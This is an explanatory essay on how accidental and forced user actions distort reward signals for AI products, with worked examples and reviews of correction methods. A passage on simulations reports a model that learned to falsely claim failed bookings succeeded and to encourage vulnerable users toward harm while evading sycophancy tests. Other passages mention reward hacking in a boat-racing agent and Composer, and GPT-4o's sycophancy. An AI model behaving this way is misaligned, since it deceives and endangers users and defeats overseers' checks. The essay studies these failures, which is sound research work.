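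OpenAI considered return visits later, when it chose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the choice. OpenAI made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some users. According to four employees, people preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

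The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway, citing positive signals from people who had tried it. The company's account mentions "usage patterns" among the test results but doesn't name return visits. Nothing published shows how much weight the return rate carried compared with the ratings. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic.

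Accidental openings of the app are an unlikely explanation for HH's success. OpenAI compared versions among different groups of users, and if stray taps were equally common in each group, they would cancel out. With the false-use rate u and the hit rate h the same for both versions, the difference in recorded use is

r₂ − r₁ = (h − u)(w₂ − w₁)

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of people who want each version. Slips make the difference smaller but can't reverse it while h is greater than u. The comparison fails if the version itself changes u, for example by ending its answers with something that people feel they have to respond to. HH's eagerness to continue the conversation makes this possible, but no one has published a measurement. False records that depend on the answer in this way do the most harm in training too, as the next section explains.

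A simpler objection to return visits as a goal is that frequent use is weak evidence that the product is helping. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The objection holds even if the reason is that unhappy people use ChatGPT more.

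OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) nevertheless defended return visits as a measure. It said that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get what they came for, and that users returning daily, weekly or monthly shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

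### What companies leave out

Companies publish little about what they train on. None of Cursor, OpenAI or the four research teams reports what share of its records is accidental or forced. Jackson and colleagues call live training "noisy" but do not separate accidental interactions from differences in taste or chance. Liu and colleagues also call user feedback noisy, but the noise they measured consisted of misread messages and praise for harmful answers.

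Cursor has been unusually open about its mistakes, but it has not said which actions it rewards in Composer or how much each one counts. When the Sequoia Capital interviewer asked about the reward signal for Composer 2, Cassano declined to answer, though he later mentioned looking for signs that users were "happy or sad". OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" after the GPT-4o episode but gave no details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether either company removes accidental records, or whether removing them would make much difference.

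Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on prompts, code and editor actions when a user turns off "Privacy Mode". Programmers with confidential code are probably less likely to do that, so the training data will underrepresent their slips and preferences. JetBrains, which makes competing programming tools, says it wants edit histories and prompts as well as anonymous usage statistics because the statistics record how people use a feature but not whether the AI did the job. Its users can change their data settings at any time, unless their employer has opted in on their behalf.

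## What contaminated signals do to a learned reward

Whether a company needs to remove accidental records depends less on their number than on whether some answers attract more of them than others. Suppose a chatbot can give two answers to a request, and 30% of users want answer A while 25% want answer B. Everyone who wants an answer copies it, so the hit rate h is 1, and 5% of those who don't want it copy it by mistake. The logged copy rates will be 33.5% for A and 28.75% for B.

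A reward model trained on this log would still rank A above B. The mistakes have only narrowed the gap from 5 percentage points to 4.75. The developer now needs about 730 users per answer, instead of about 610, for the expected gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

Now suppose that B's false-use rate u is 15%, perhaps because its copy button sits where people tap to scroll.

| Answer | Users who want it | False-use rate | Recorded rate |
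| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| B, with as many slips as A | 25% | 5% | 28.75% |
| B, with more slips | 25% | 15% | 36.25% |

B now looks better than A, and more data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. B would rank first in the log about 86% of the time with 730 users per answer, and almost always with 10,000. The order flips once B's false-use rate passes about 11%.

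Differences in slip rate between users are harmless by themselves. If one user in ten slips 32% of the time and the others 2%, the average is still 5%, and A stays ahead as long as both answers reach the same mix of people. Slips cause problems when they correlate with a feature of the answer, such as its length or a code box. The reward model can then learn that people like long answers or code boxes, and it will apply this to new answers.

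*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear formula for the recorded rate in its work on reward models, and lets both error rates vary from one response to the next. It notes that one generally can't determine these rates from noisy feedback alone. A recorded rate of 36.25% could mean that 25% of users want the answer and 15% of the rest slip, that about 33% want it and 5% of the rest slip, or that 36.25% want it and nobody slips. The paper focuses mainly on annotators who disagree or make mistakes, but the same algebra applies to slips.

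The hit rate can vary too. Wang and colleagues stress that some responses are more likely than others to prompt any recorded action. Suppose 80% of the people who want a block of code copy it, but only 10% of those who want a one-line fact do, since they can just read it. If nobody copies by accident, code that 25% of users want has a copy rate of 20%, and a fact that 30% want has a copy rate of 3%. A company that removed every accidental record would still train its chatbot to favor code.

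### When the user had only one option

Forced use needs a different analysis, because the person had nothing to choose between. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence that they disliked what it was about to do. In the standard model, the probability that a person picks option c is

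P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

Here R(c) is how much the person values option c, and the sum runs over all the options c′ they had. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is high they almost always choose the option they value most.

With only one option, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so P(c) is 1 whatever the value of R(c). The record should therefore leave a learner's beliefs about the user unchanged. But if the learner assumes that the user could also have avoided the feature, the probability of use becomes

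P(use) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is the value of using the feature minus the value of avoiding it. Use is now more likely when Δ is high, so the learner treats every use as a sign that the person likes the feature.

A few forced uses are enough to mislead the learner. Suppose it starts out undecided between Δ = 1 (the user likes the feature) and Δ = −1 (the user dislikes it), with β = 1. After one forced use, it puts the chance that the user likes the feature at 73%, and after three, at 95%. The correct probability is still 50%, because the user had no choice. Strava's AI comments, which users couldn't turn off, would lead the learner to the 95% estimate after three workouts.

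Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get an implicit set of options wrong because it can't observe the set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the consequences. In its opening example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the plain packet, which is cheaper and has more peanuts, will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. The shopper missed an available option, as a user might miss an off switch three menus deep.

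In the experiments, simulated people demonstrated routes across small grids that contained lava. A robot used a wrong set of options to infer from each route what the person valued, then planned its own route. Regret measures how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set, so negative regret means the error helped. Each average comes from 24 tests.

| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
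| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, others wrongly included | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, others wrongly included | 2.06 |

The errors were harmless on average when the best option was available to the person. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from the true set and the assumed set, and if swapping the two sets gives an equally likely case. Each harmful error is then offset by the swapped case, which helps just as much.

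The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret, the worst being 24.7. These cases occur when the robot's list contains only the person's choice and better alternatives. The robot then infers that the person wanted the worst option on the list, when it was actually the one they wanted least.

Forced use that the person wants anyway fits the second row. The learner wrongly assumes the user could have avoided the feature, but correctly concludes that the user likes it. Unwanted forced use fits the fourth row, where average regret was moderate, but it lacks the safeguard that limits the damage there. If a person had at least two options and the robot's list includes them all, the list must contain something worse than what the person picked. Under forced use, the person had only one option and so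 turned down nothing worse. The learner compares only "use" and "avoid", and concludes that the user prefers the worse of the two.

Microsoft's Australian subscribers are an intermediate case. If the regulator's account is right, many of them knew only that they could pay more for a plan with Copilot or cancel. Someone who renewed but would have preferred the Classic plan still showed that they preferred the Copilot plan to cancelling. A reward learned on the assumption that they knew of all three options will correctly rank the Copilot plan above cancelling, but will wrongly rank it above Classic.

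Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume too many options rather than too few. This is bad advice for forced use, where the learner reaches a false conclusion because it assumes an option the user didn't have. Their results also come from toy environments with mostly random sets of options, which they admit is unrealistic. In their one test of a plausible human bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava, and the regret was 0.67. Users who never think to look for an off switch may mislead a learner in a similar way.

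### An autocomplete example

Under Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, mistaken acceptances would lead the model to show suggestions that fewer programmers want. An invented example puts a number on what this costs them. Suppose a code editor gains 1 point when it shows a suggestion that the programmer wants and accepts, and loses 0.5 for any other suggestion it shows, because it interrupted for nothing. If programmers accept everything they want, and p is the chance that they want a given suggestion, showing it is worth on average

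p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

The editor should therefore show suggestions that have more than a one-third chance of being wanted.

Now suppose programmers accept 10% of unwanted suggestions by mistake, and the editor counts each one as a success. The recorded acceptance rate is 0.1 + 0.9p, so the average recorded reward is 1.35p − 0.35, which is positive when p is above about 26%.

| Chance that the programmer wants it | True value | Recorded reward |
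| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 26% | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The editor will now show suggestions from 26% upwards, and a suggestion at 26% leaves the programmer 0.11 worse off on average. The damage is limited because suggestions that hardly anyone wants still earn a negative reward.

Uneven slips do more harm here too. Suppose programmers accept 30% of unwanted suggestions at the start of a line, where many press Tab to indent, but only 1% in the middle of a word. The threshold stays near 33% in the middle of a word but falls to about 5% at the start of a line, where showing a suggestion at the threshold loses 0.43 of reward on average. The editor would learn to interrupt programmers most where they press Tab to indent.

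The share of acceptances that are mistakes is unknown, but several studies show how often people delete or edit what they accepted. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) found that users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but only 49.1% when the researchers left out those that users then deleted or heavily edited. About a quarter of the acceptances therefore didn't last, though this share can't be treated as the rate of mistakes because people also accept suggestions as rough drafts. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, participants tended to accept suggestions they didn't particularly need if these resembled what they had meant to write. One participant accepted a whole line and then deleted more than half of it. Students in *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) immediately modified the text in 53 of the 71 cases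 where they typed a suggestion out by hand, even though typing it would seem to show more commitment than pressing a key.

Acceptance can be a poor reward even when no one accepts a suggestion by mistake. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) define a suggestion's value as the time it saves minus the time spent waiting for, checking and editing it. They couldn't estimate these times well from logs, so they estimated the chance of acceptance instead, using about 169,000 suggestions GitHub Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. This worked fairly well for deciding whether to show a suggestion. In a test on past data, their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected about 95% of those.

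A model trained on acceptances worked badly for deciding which suggestion to show. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used the model to score the pieces. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the highest-scoring piece was no longer than a fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems, and was only the first token for at least 40. A very short suggestion is more likely to be right, so people are more likely to accept it, but it saves them almost nothing. The researchers caution that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which could have caused part of the bias.

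Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled their own activity, for example as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. Ordinary logs don't contain these labels, but a system that decides when to show suggestions can still learn when programmers are likely to accept them.

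### When the system controls timing or layout

If a product can influence how often people slip, it can increase its reward by causing slips. With h = 1, the recorded rate is w + u(1 − w), where w is the share of users who want what the product offers. Raising w by one percentage point raises the recorded rate by 1 − u points, and raising u by one point raises it by 1 − w points. For answer B in its original form (w = 25%, u = 5%), these gains are 0.95 and 0.75 points, so a one-point increase in u raises the recorded rate about four-fifths as much as a one-point increase in w. It is also usually easier to increase slips by moving a button than to increase w by writing a better answer.

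Suppose the code editor can choose between two moments for its suggestions. The numbers are again invented.

| Moment | Programmers who want the suggestion | False-use rate | Recorded acceptance | Recorded reward | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a pause | 40% | 2% | 41% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| At the start of a line | 20% | 40% | 52% | 0.28 | −0.20 |

Training will shift suggestions from pauses to the starts of lines because they earn more reward there. The acceptance rate will climb from 41% towards 52% while the suggestions go from slightly useful to harmful. More of the next round's data will then come from the starts of lines, and the model will train on those slips as well. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) describes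 interfaces as places where adaptive systems collect data, which creates feedback loops that need no further involvement from developers. The paper's account is conceptual and includes no measurements of such a loop.

The way suggestions are displayed can affect what users appear to want. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a test that kept the same model but stopped showing suggestions again after users had ignored them. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. A new model with its own display changes reduced dismissals by 10.1%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If Microsoft had used dismissals as a penalty in training, the penalty would have depended heavily on a display setting. Microsoft avoided this particular problem because the model's reward came from another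 language model that graded the proposed edits.

Controlling when suggestions appear can also help users. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tended to follow longer gaps between suggestions, perhaps because programmers had more time to think. This is only a correlation, but if the explanation is right, an editor that learned to wait would raise its acceptance rate by being less annoying. In the log, it would look the same as an editor that had learned to show suggestions just as people pressed Tab for another reason.

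Users can sometimes break the loop by adapting. If programmers get used to suggestions at the start of a line and their false-use rate there falls from 40% to 10%, recorded acceptance drops to 28% and the reward turns negative, so the editor goes back to waiting for pauses. Users can't correct forced use this way, because they have no way to avoid it. The system also has to try the harmful behaviour before training can reinforce it. An editor that never shows suggestions at the start of a line can't learn that slips are common there.

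### Evidence from theory, simulations and products

The difference between even and uneven slips reflects a broader distinction in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish noisy rewards, which can still be right on average, from corrupted rewards, which may be consistently wrong in particular situations. In one of their real examples, an AI trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

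They also explain that such an error can last because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns the reward of a situation only by being in it. If the reward there is falsely high, every visit confirms it, and nothing the system sees elsewhere contradicts it. The code editor has this problem at the start of a line, where more visits bring more slips.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can cope with every possible corruption. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, every environment has a mirror environment in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R and the corruption changes so that the learner observes the same rewards. The learner has to behave the same way in both, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Its worst-case regret (here, the true reward it misses compared with the best possible behaviour) is therefore at least half that of the worst possible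 learner.

A second theorem shows that knowing about the problem may not be enough. Even if at most two situations have corrupted rewards and good outcomes are plentiful, a learner designed to maximise the true reward can end up with an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of situations that might be corrupted. With 100 such situations, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Both theorems describe worst cases and don't show that real products come close to them. But they do show that a company needs some assumption about the errors or some other source of evidence to correct its records, which the methods in the next section are meant to supply.

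In simulations, language models can find and exploit weaknesses in user feedback. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a travel-booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, but they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk users out of travelling.

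In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some of them gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while it treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

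Those ratings were deliberate, so the experiments didn't test slips, but the algebra suggests that slips carry a similar risk. Suppose 2% of programmers accept half of all unwanted suggestions by mistake, perhaps because of a hand tremor, and everyone else accepts 1% of them. The average false-use rate is only about 2%, but in the autocomplete example, an editor that can recognise the first group earns an average recorded reward of at least 0.25 for every suggestion it shows them, even if they want none.

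One objection is that Williams and colleagues used language models as users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They concede that one of their scenarios is unrealistic, and they didn't test real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones. This is plausible for flattery but less so for slips, because the model would have to identify the people who slip and have some control over what makes them slip.

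Evidence from real products covers parts of the loop. The share of very short ad clicks on Yahoo changed after one app altered its interface, which suggests that layout affects slip rates. Jackson and colleagues reported that Composer learned to exploit gaps in Cursor's records. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI added users' ratings to its rewards. There seems to be no published case of a deployed language model learning to cause accidental or forced interactions. Such a case would be easy to miss because its most visible symptom would be a rising acceptance rate.

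## Methods for correcting the training signal

Implicit feedback can be wrong because a satisfied user left no record, or because the recorded user didn't want the thing they used. ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on behaviour such as copying an answer, corrects only for the missing records.

### ImplicitRM and the missing records

Wang and colleagues treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

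Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user wants the answer and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on an answer of this kind, and 0 if not. The log contains only Y, which is 1 if the user copied the answer. Every answer therefore belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Wants the answer | Inclined to act | What the log contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
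| Negative and active | No | Yes | No copy |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No copy |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No copy |

The naive method counts every missing copy as a rejection, including those from people who read a good answer and moved on. ImplicitRM instead divides each missing copy among the three groups that could have produced it. Two small neural networks receive the same numerical summary of the prompt and answer. One estimates the chance p that the user wants the answer, and the other estimates the chance t that the user is inclined to act. Training alternates between two steps:

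1. Use the current p and t to calculate how likely each answer is to belong to each group.
2. Hold these probabilities fixed and adjust both networks to match them. The preference network learns from the total for the two positive groups, and the action network from the total for the two active groups.

Suppose nobody copied an answer, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the user wanted it (p) and a 50% chance that the user was inclined to act (t). The chance of no copy was 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), which includes a 30% chance that the user wanted the answer but was not inclined to act. Since 30/70 is about 43%, the missing copy counts as 43% of a positive example and 57% of a negative one for the preference network.

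Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimated group probabilities are correct, this training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one computed from the true preferences. This condition is hard to meet because the copy rate depends only on the product of p and t. A rate of 30% could come from p = 60% and t = 50%, or from p = 50% and t = 60%. The equations also treat the two networks identically, so swapping them would fit the log equally well. Something other than the log, such as the networks' random starting values, must determine which one ends up measuring preference.

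In tests on three public datasets, ImplicitRM still recovered the true labels better than the other methods tested. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Dataset | Naive method | Best older method | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

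Older methods already achieved roughly 85% of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive method. That improvement was largest when few satisfied users left a record. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of the good answers had a recorded copy action, and about 0.10 when 90% did.

However, these tests used simulated users. Wang and colleagues converted existing ratings, some of them by GPT-4, into good and bad labels and hid some of the good ones. According to their appendix, the simulated users acted on every good answer, and some records of those actions were then deleted at random. The simulated users were no more likely to copy code than one-line facts, although Wang and colleagues invented the method because of such differences.

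The simulation may also make the naive method look worse than it is. If the log contains a random share of the good answers, a naive model's scores will be too low but roughly in the right order. A reward model mainly needs the right order, but R² also penalises scores for being too low. The tests on trained language models are more informative. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the naive reward gave safe responses to 83.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 90.6% for the best older method and 92.6% for ImplicitRM.

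A test on real behaviour would need logs from people who also stated their preferences. Chang and colleagues collected such data in their mouse-tracking experiment, but not enough to train a model that separates preference from the inclination to act.

### Adding the false records

Under Y = Y* × T, a copy can come only from someone who wanted the answer, so ImplicitRM leaves out misclicks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. With false uses included, the recorded rate is again

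r = hw + u(1 − w)

Suppose 10% of users want an answer (w), 80% of those copy it (h), and 4% of the others copy it by mistake (u). The recorded copy rate is then 0.08 + 0.036 = 11.6%, and only 69% of the copies come from people who wanted the answer (0.08/0.116). ImplicitRM would count every copy as positive. Even with the correct value of h, it would estimate that 14.5% of users want the answer (0.116/0.8) instead of 10%.

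The correction accounts for users who copy the answer without wanting it. Each copy then counts as 69% of a positive example. Of every 1,000 users, 884 don't copy the answer, but 20 of those want it, so each missing copy counts as about 2% of a positive example. Averaged over all users, these weights come to 10%, which is the share of users who want the answer.

The calculation needs h and u, and a single click rate can't provide them. Even with h fixed at 80%, the same log fits a wide range of demand:

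| Assumed false-use rate | Share of users who want the answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 14.5% |
| 4% | 10% |
| 8% | 5% |
| 11.6% | 0% |

If h is also unknown, the range is wider still. A company has to learn something about its users' mistakes in another way.

### Placebo buttons, audits and undo

A company can estimate u by showing people something that nobody could want and counting how often they use it. The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, did this with blank advertisements. McConnell, an executive there, said the test cost $480 and concluded that a click rate of 0.04% may not indicate anything in particular. According to *Is the online ad industry a fraud?* (2012), a short blog post based on press coverage, the blank advertisement got twice as many clicks as the average brand advertisement and only one fewer click per 10,000 views than the average banner.

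McConnell conceded that a blank box differs from an advertisement. Some people may click on an empty box out of curiosity, which would make u look too high for ordinary advertisements. A placebo in a chatbot should therefore look like a normal button and sit where the real one does. If the true value of u is 4%, showing the placebo to about 5,900 people would estimate it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. In the example above, that would place w between 9.4% and 10.6% if h were known.

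The estimate applies only to the layout the company tested, so if one kind of answer puts the copy button where people's thumbs rest, that layout needs its own placebo. The test also annoys people who press the button expecting it to work, and it provides no information about h.

A company can measure both error rates by asking a random sample of users, including those who left no record, whether they wanted the answer. If 11.6% of users copied the answer, and 69% of those who copied it and 2.3% of those who didn't wanted it, then w, the share of users who wanted the answer, is 0.69 × 11.6% + 0.023 × 88.4%, or 10%. Auditing only the copies would show how many are false but not how many people wanted the answer without copying it.

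In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues extend this idea to error rates that differ from one answer to the next. Their method needs a small set of answers with known preferences and works in four steps:

1. A network guesses h and u for every answer in the log.
2. The method converts each record y, which is 1 for a use and 0 for none, into a corrected preference (y − u)/(h − u).
3. It matches the corrected log to the known answers as cheaply as possible, a technique called optimal transport. A match costs more if the two answers differ in meaning or in preference.
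4. It adjusts the guesses to reduce the total cost, then trains the reward model with a loss (the measure of error that training minimises) based on the final estimates.

With h at 80% and u at 4%, a copy is corrected to 1.26 and a missing copy to −0.05. Neither value is a possible preference for one person, but the average over all users is exactly 10%. Pan and colleagues prove that training on the corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are right and h is greater than u for every answer.

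The correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close together. For a default-on feature with h at 95% and u at 90%, a use counts as 2 and a non-use as −18, so a handful of people who turned the feature off would dominate the training. Small errors in the estimated rates would also change these values greatly. If use is fully forced, h equals u and the formula divides by zero.

Pan and colleagues expect the known answers to come from expert audits or repeated annotation. This works better for correcting noisy annotators than for correcting users' slips, since an expert can judge whether an answer is good but not whether a particular user meant to copy it. If experts and users disagree, the method will treat sincere choices as errors. One of the paper's examples does this by counting people's choice of a sympathetic reply over a practical one as noise, on the assumption that they truly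 prefer the practical reply.

Quick reversals are easier to collect as evidence, because products already record them. Suppose 1,000 users produce 80 wanted acceptances of a suggestion and 36 mistaken ones, and within a few seconds they undo 70% of the mistaken ones and 5% of the wanted ones. Removing the reversed acceptances raises the wanted share from 69% to 88%. The undo rate alone isn't enough to calculate u, because some people leave their mistakes in place and others reverse a choice they meant to make. A small audit could measure how often each happens. This method also works only for actions that leave something to undo, unlike copying, where a person who copies the wrong paragraph just copies another one.

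### Inferring preferences from two defaults

People who leave a default-on feature running have made no accidental action to undo. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) instead compares people who face opposite defaults. Suppose a company turns a feature on for a random half of its users and off for the other half, and 70% of the first group and 10% of the second use it.

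The 10% who turn the feature on themselves would presumably also use it if it were already on, so they always choose it. The 30% who turn it off always refuse it. The remaining 60% follow the default. Among people with a stable choice, the share who want the feature is

10% / (10% + 30%) = 25%

The company sees each person under only one default, so it can't tell which of the people using the default-on version would have chosen it. It can calculate the shares anyway, because random assignment makes the two halves alike. The result depends on four assumptions:

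- The default changes what people do but not what they want. This fails if people come to like the feature by using it, as some Google users did with Bing.
- The default each person faces is unrelated to their preferences. Random assignment guarantees this, whereas Microsoft's exemption of European customers from the Copilot installation does not.
- People who would make the same choice under both defaults want what they choose.
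- Nobody uses the feature only when it is off by default, for example because they resent being steered.

Slips break the third assumption. If 3 of every 10 people who used the feature when it was off had opened it by accident, the stable choosers in favour would drop from 10% to 7% of users, while those against would stay at 30%. The share who want it would then fall from 25% to 19%.

When the fourth assumption fails, the estimate moves towards 50%. Suppose 5% of users always do the opposite of the default. They then make up half of the 10% and a sixth of the 30%, so the true split is 5% in favour and 25% against, which puts the true share in favour at 17%. The original estimate of 25% was below half, so it is an upper limit on the true share if the other assumptions hold.

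The two percentages don't show what the 60% who follow the default want. The share of all users who want the feature could be from 10%, if none of the default-followers want it, to 70%, if all of them do. If some users choose the opposite of whatever the default is, Goldin and Reck's bounds widen to 0% and 80%.

The 25% can be applied to everyone if following the default depends on something unrelated to the feature, such as how busy a person is. But people may also act only when they care enough. If those who dislike an AI panel find it infuriating and those who like it find it mildly useful, most of the critics will turn it off, but many of the fans won't bother to turn it on. The share of people who want the feature would then be higher among the 60% than among the stable choosers.

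Goldin and Reck found a difference of this kind in data on workplace pensions, where some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. A sizable majority of employees who would choose the same way under either default wanted to enrol. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to want the pension, so looking only at the consistent employees understated demand.

They propose two ways to learn about default-followers. One is to calculate the result separately for groups that differ in known ways. Suppose half of a company's customers are programmers and half are managers:

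| Group | Use when off | Use when on | Follow the default | Stable choosers who want it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers | 18% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| Managers | 2% | 82% | 80% | 10% |
| All customers | 10% | 70% | 60% | 25% |

The 25% figure gives too much weight to programmers because more of them have a stable choice. Weighting the two groups equally gives 20%. The 20% figure is correct only if, within each group, people who follow the default are as likely to want the feature as those who don't.

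The other way is to change how strongly the default affects people without changing what they want, for example by showing a random half of them a prominent switch. Suppose 14% of that half use the feature when it is off by default and 55% use it when it is on by default. The share with a stable choice rises from 40% to 59%, and the share who always choose the feature rises from 10% to 14%. Of the people the switch prompted to choose for themselves, 4 in 19 (21%) want the feature. They may still differ from people who ignore even the prominent switch.

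Individual choices may be more useful for training than the percentages. Someone who changes a feature's default setting shows a preference much more clearly than someone who leaves it alone. These choices could therefore supply the known labels that CleanRM needs, although these labels would over-represent people with strong views.

The method can't correct data on a feature that has no off switch. Everyone in the default-on group would use it, so the formula would give 10% / (10% + 0%) = 100%. That result would describe only the people who turn the feature on when they have a choice, since nobody else could show a stable preference. Total demand could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

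### Losses and filters for wrong labels

Placebos and randomised defaults require changes to the product. Some researchers instead change how the model learns from the records it already has. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They assume that each recorded choice has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round. If L is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss is

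[(1 − ε) × L(choice as recorded) − ε × L(choice reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Subtracting the loss for the reversed choice cancels the average effect of the errors. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 10% of choices are reversed. A will then be the logged choice 66% of the time. Applying the same correction to this percentage recovers the original 70%: (66% − 10%)/(1 − 20%) = 70%.

The researchers tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews. They reversed 40% of the preferences at random and used a separate model to score how positive the reviews were, from 0 to 1. They also tried the correction in ordinary training with a reward model. The table includes label smoothing, a common remedy that makes the model less confident in every label.

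| Training method | Score with DPO | Score with a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss worked very well here, but the researchers knew the error rate because they had created the errors. For real data, they suggest trying several error rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out examples. If those examples contain the same errors, the rate that works best on them may not be the right one.

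The method also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on correct labels, where ε is the fraction of choices that are wrong. That is about 1.6 times as much data if 10% of the choices are wrong, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Its main limitation is that it assumes the same error rate in both directions. When slips are more common in one direction, they can reverse the order of two answers, as with the badly placed copy button, and a corrected loss can make this worse. Suppose 55% of people prefer A, but a fifth of them press B by mistake because it is closer to their thumb, and nobody who prefers B presses A by mistake. A then gets 44% of the logged choices. Even with the correct overall error rate of 11%, the correction gives (44% − 11%)/(1 − 22%) = 42%, which is further from the true 55% than the uncorrected 44%.

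Filters are meant to find individual wrong records. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, which doesn't need a set of known answers. It uses optimal transport to match the reward model's predictions to the recorded labels, but leaves a chosen share of the labels unmatched. It leaves out the labels that conflict with those of similar answers. For example, if a user copies one useless reply and nobody copies the many similar replies, training ignores that copy.

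The team tested SelectiveRM by reversing labels in the three datasets Wang and colleagues used. R² rose from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF, though the best older method had reached 0.275 and 0.752. The share of labels to keep should be about 1 minus the error rate, so the company again needs an estimate of how many records are wrong. Matching whole batches of answers also takes more computation than ordinary training.

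Automatic tools can give a rough estimate of that share, but they can't distinguish errors from disagreement. Pan and colleagues ran one on five public preference datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels as suspicious, depending on the dataset. The highest figures came from two large collections of human preferences, where the flagged labels may reflect differences in taste rather than errors.

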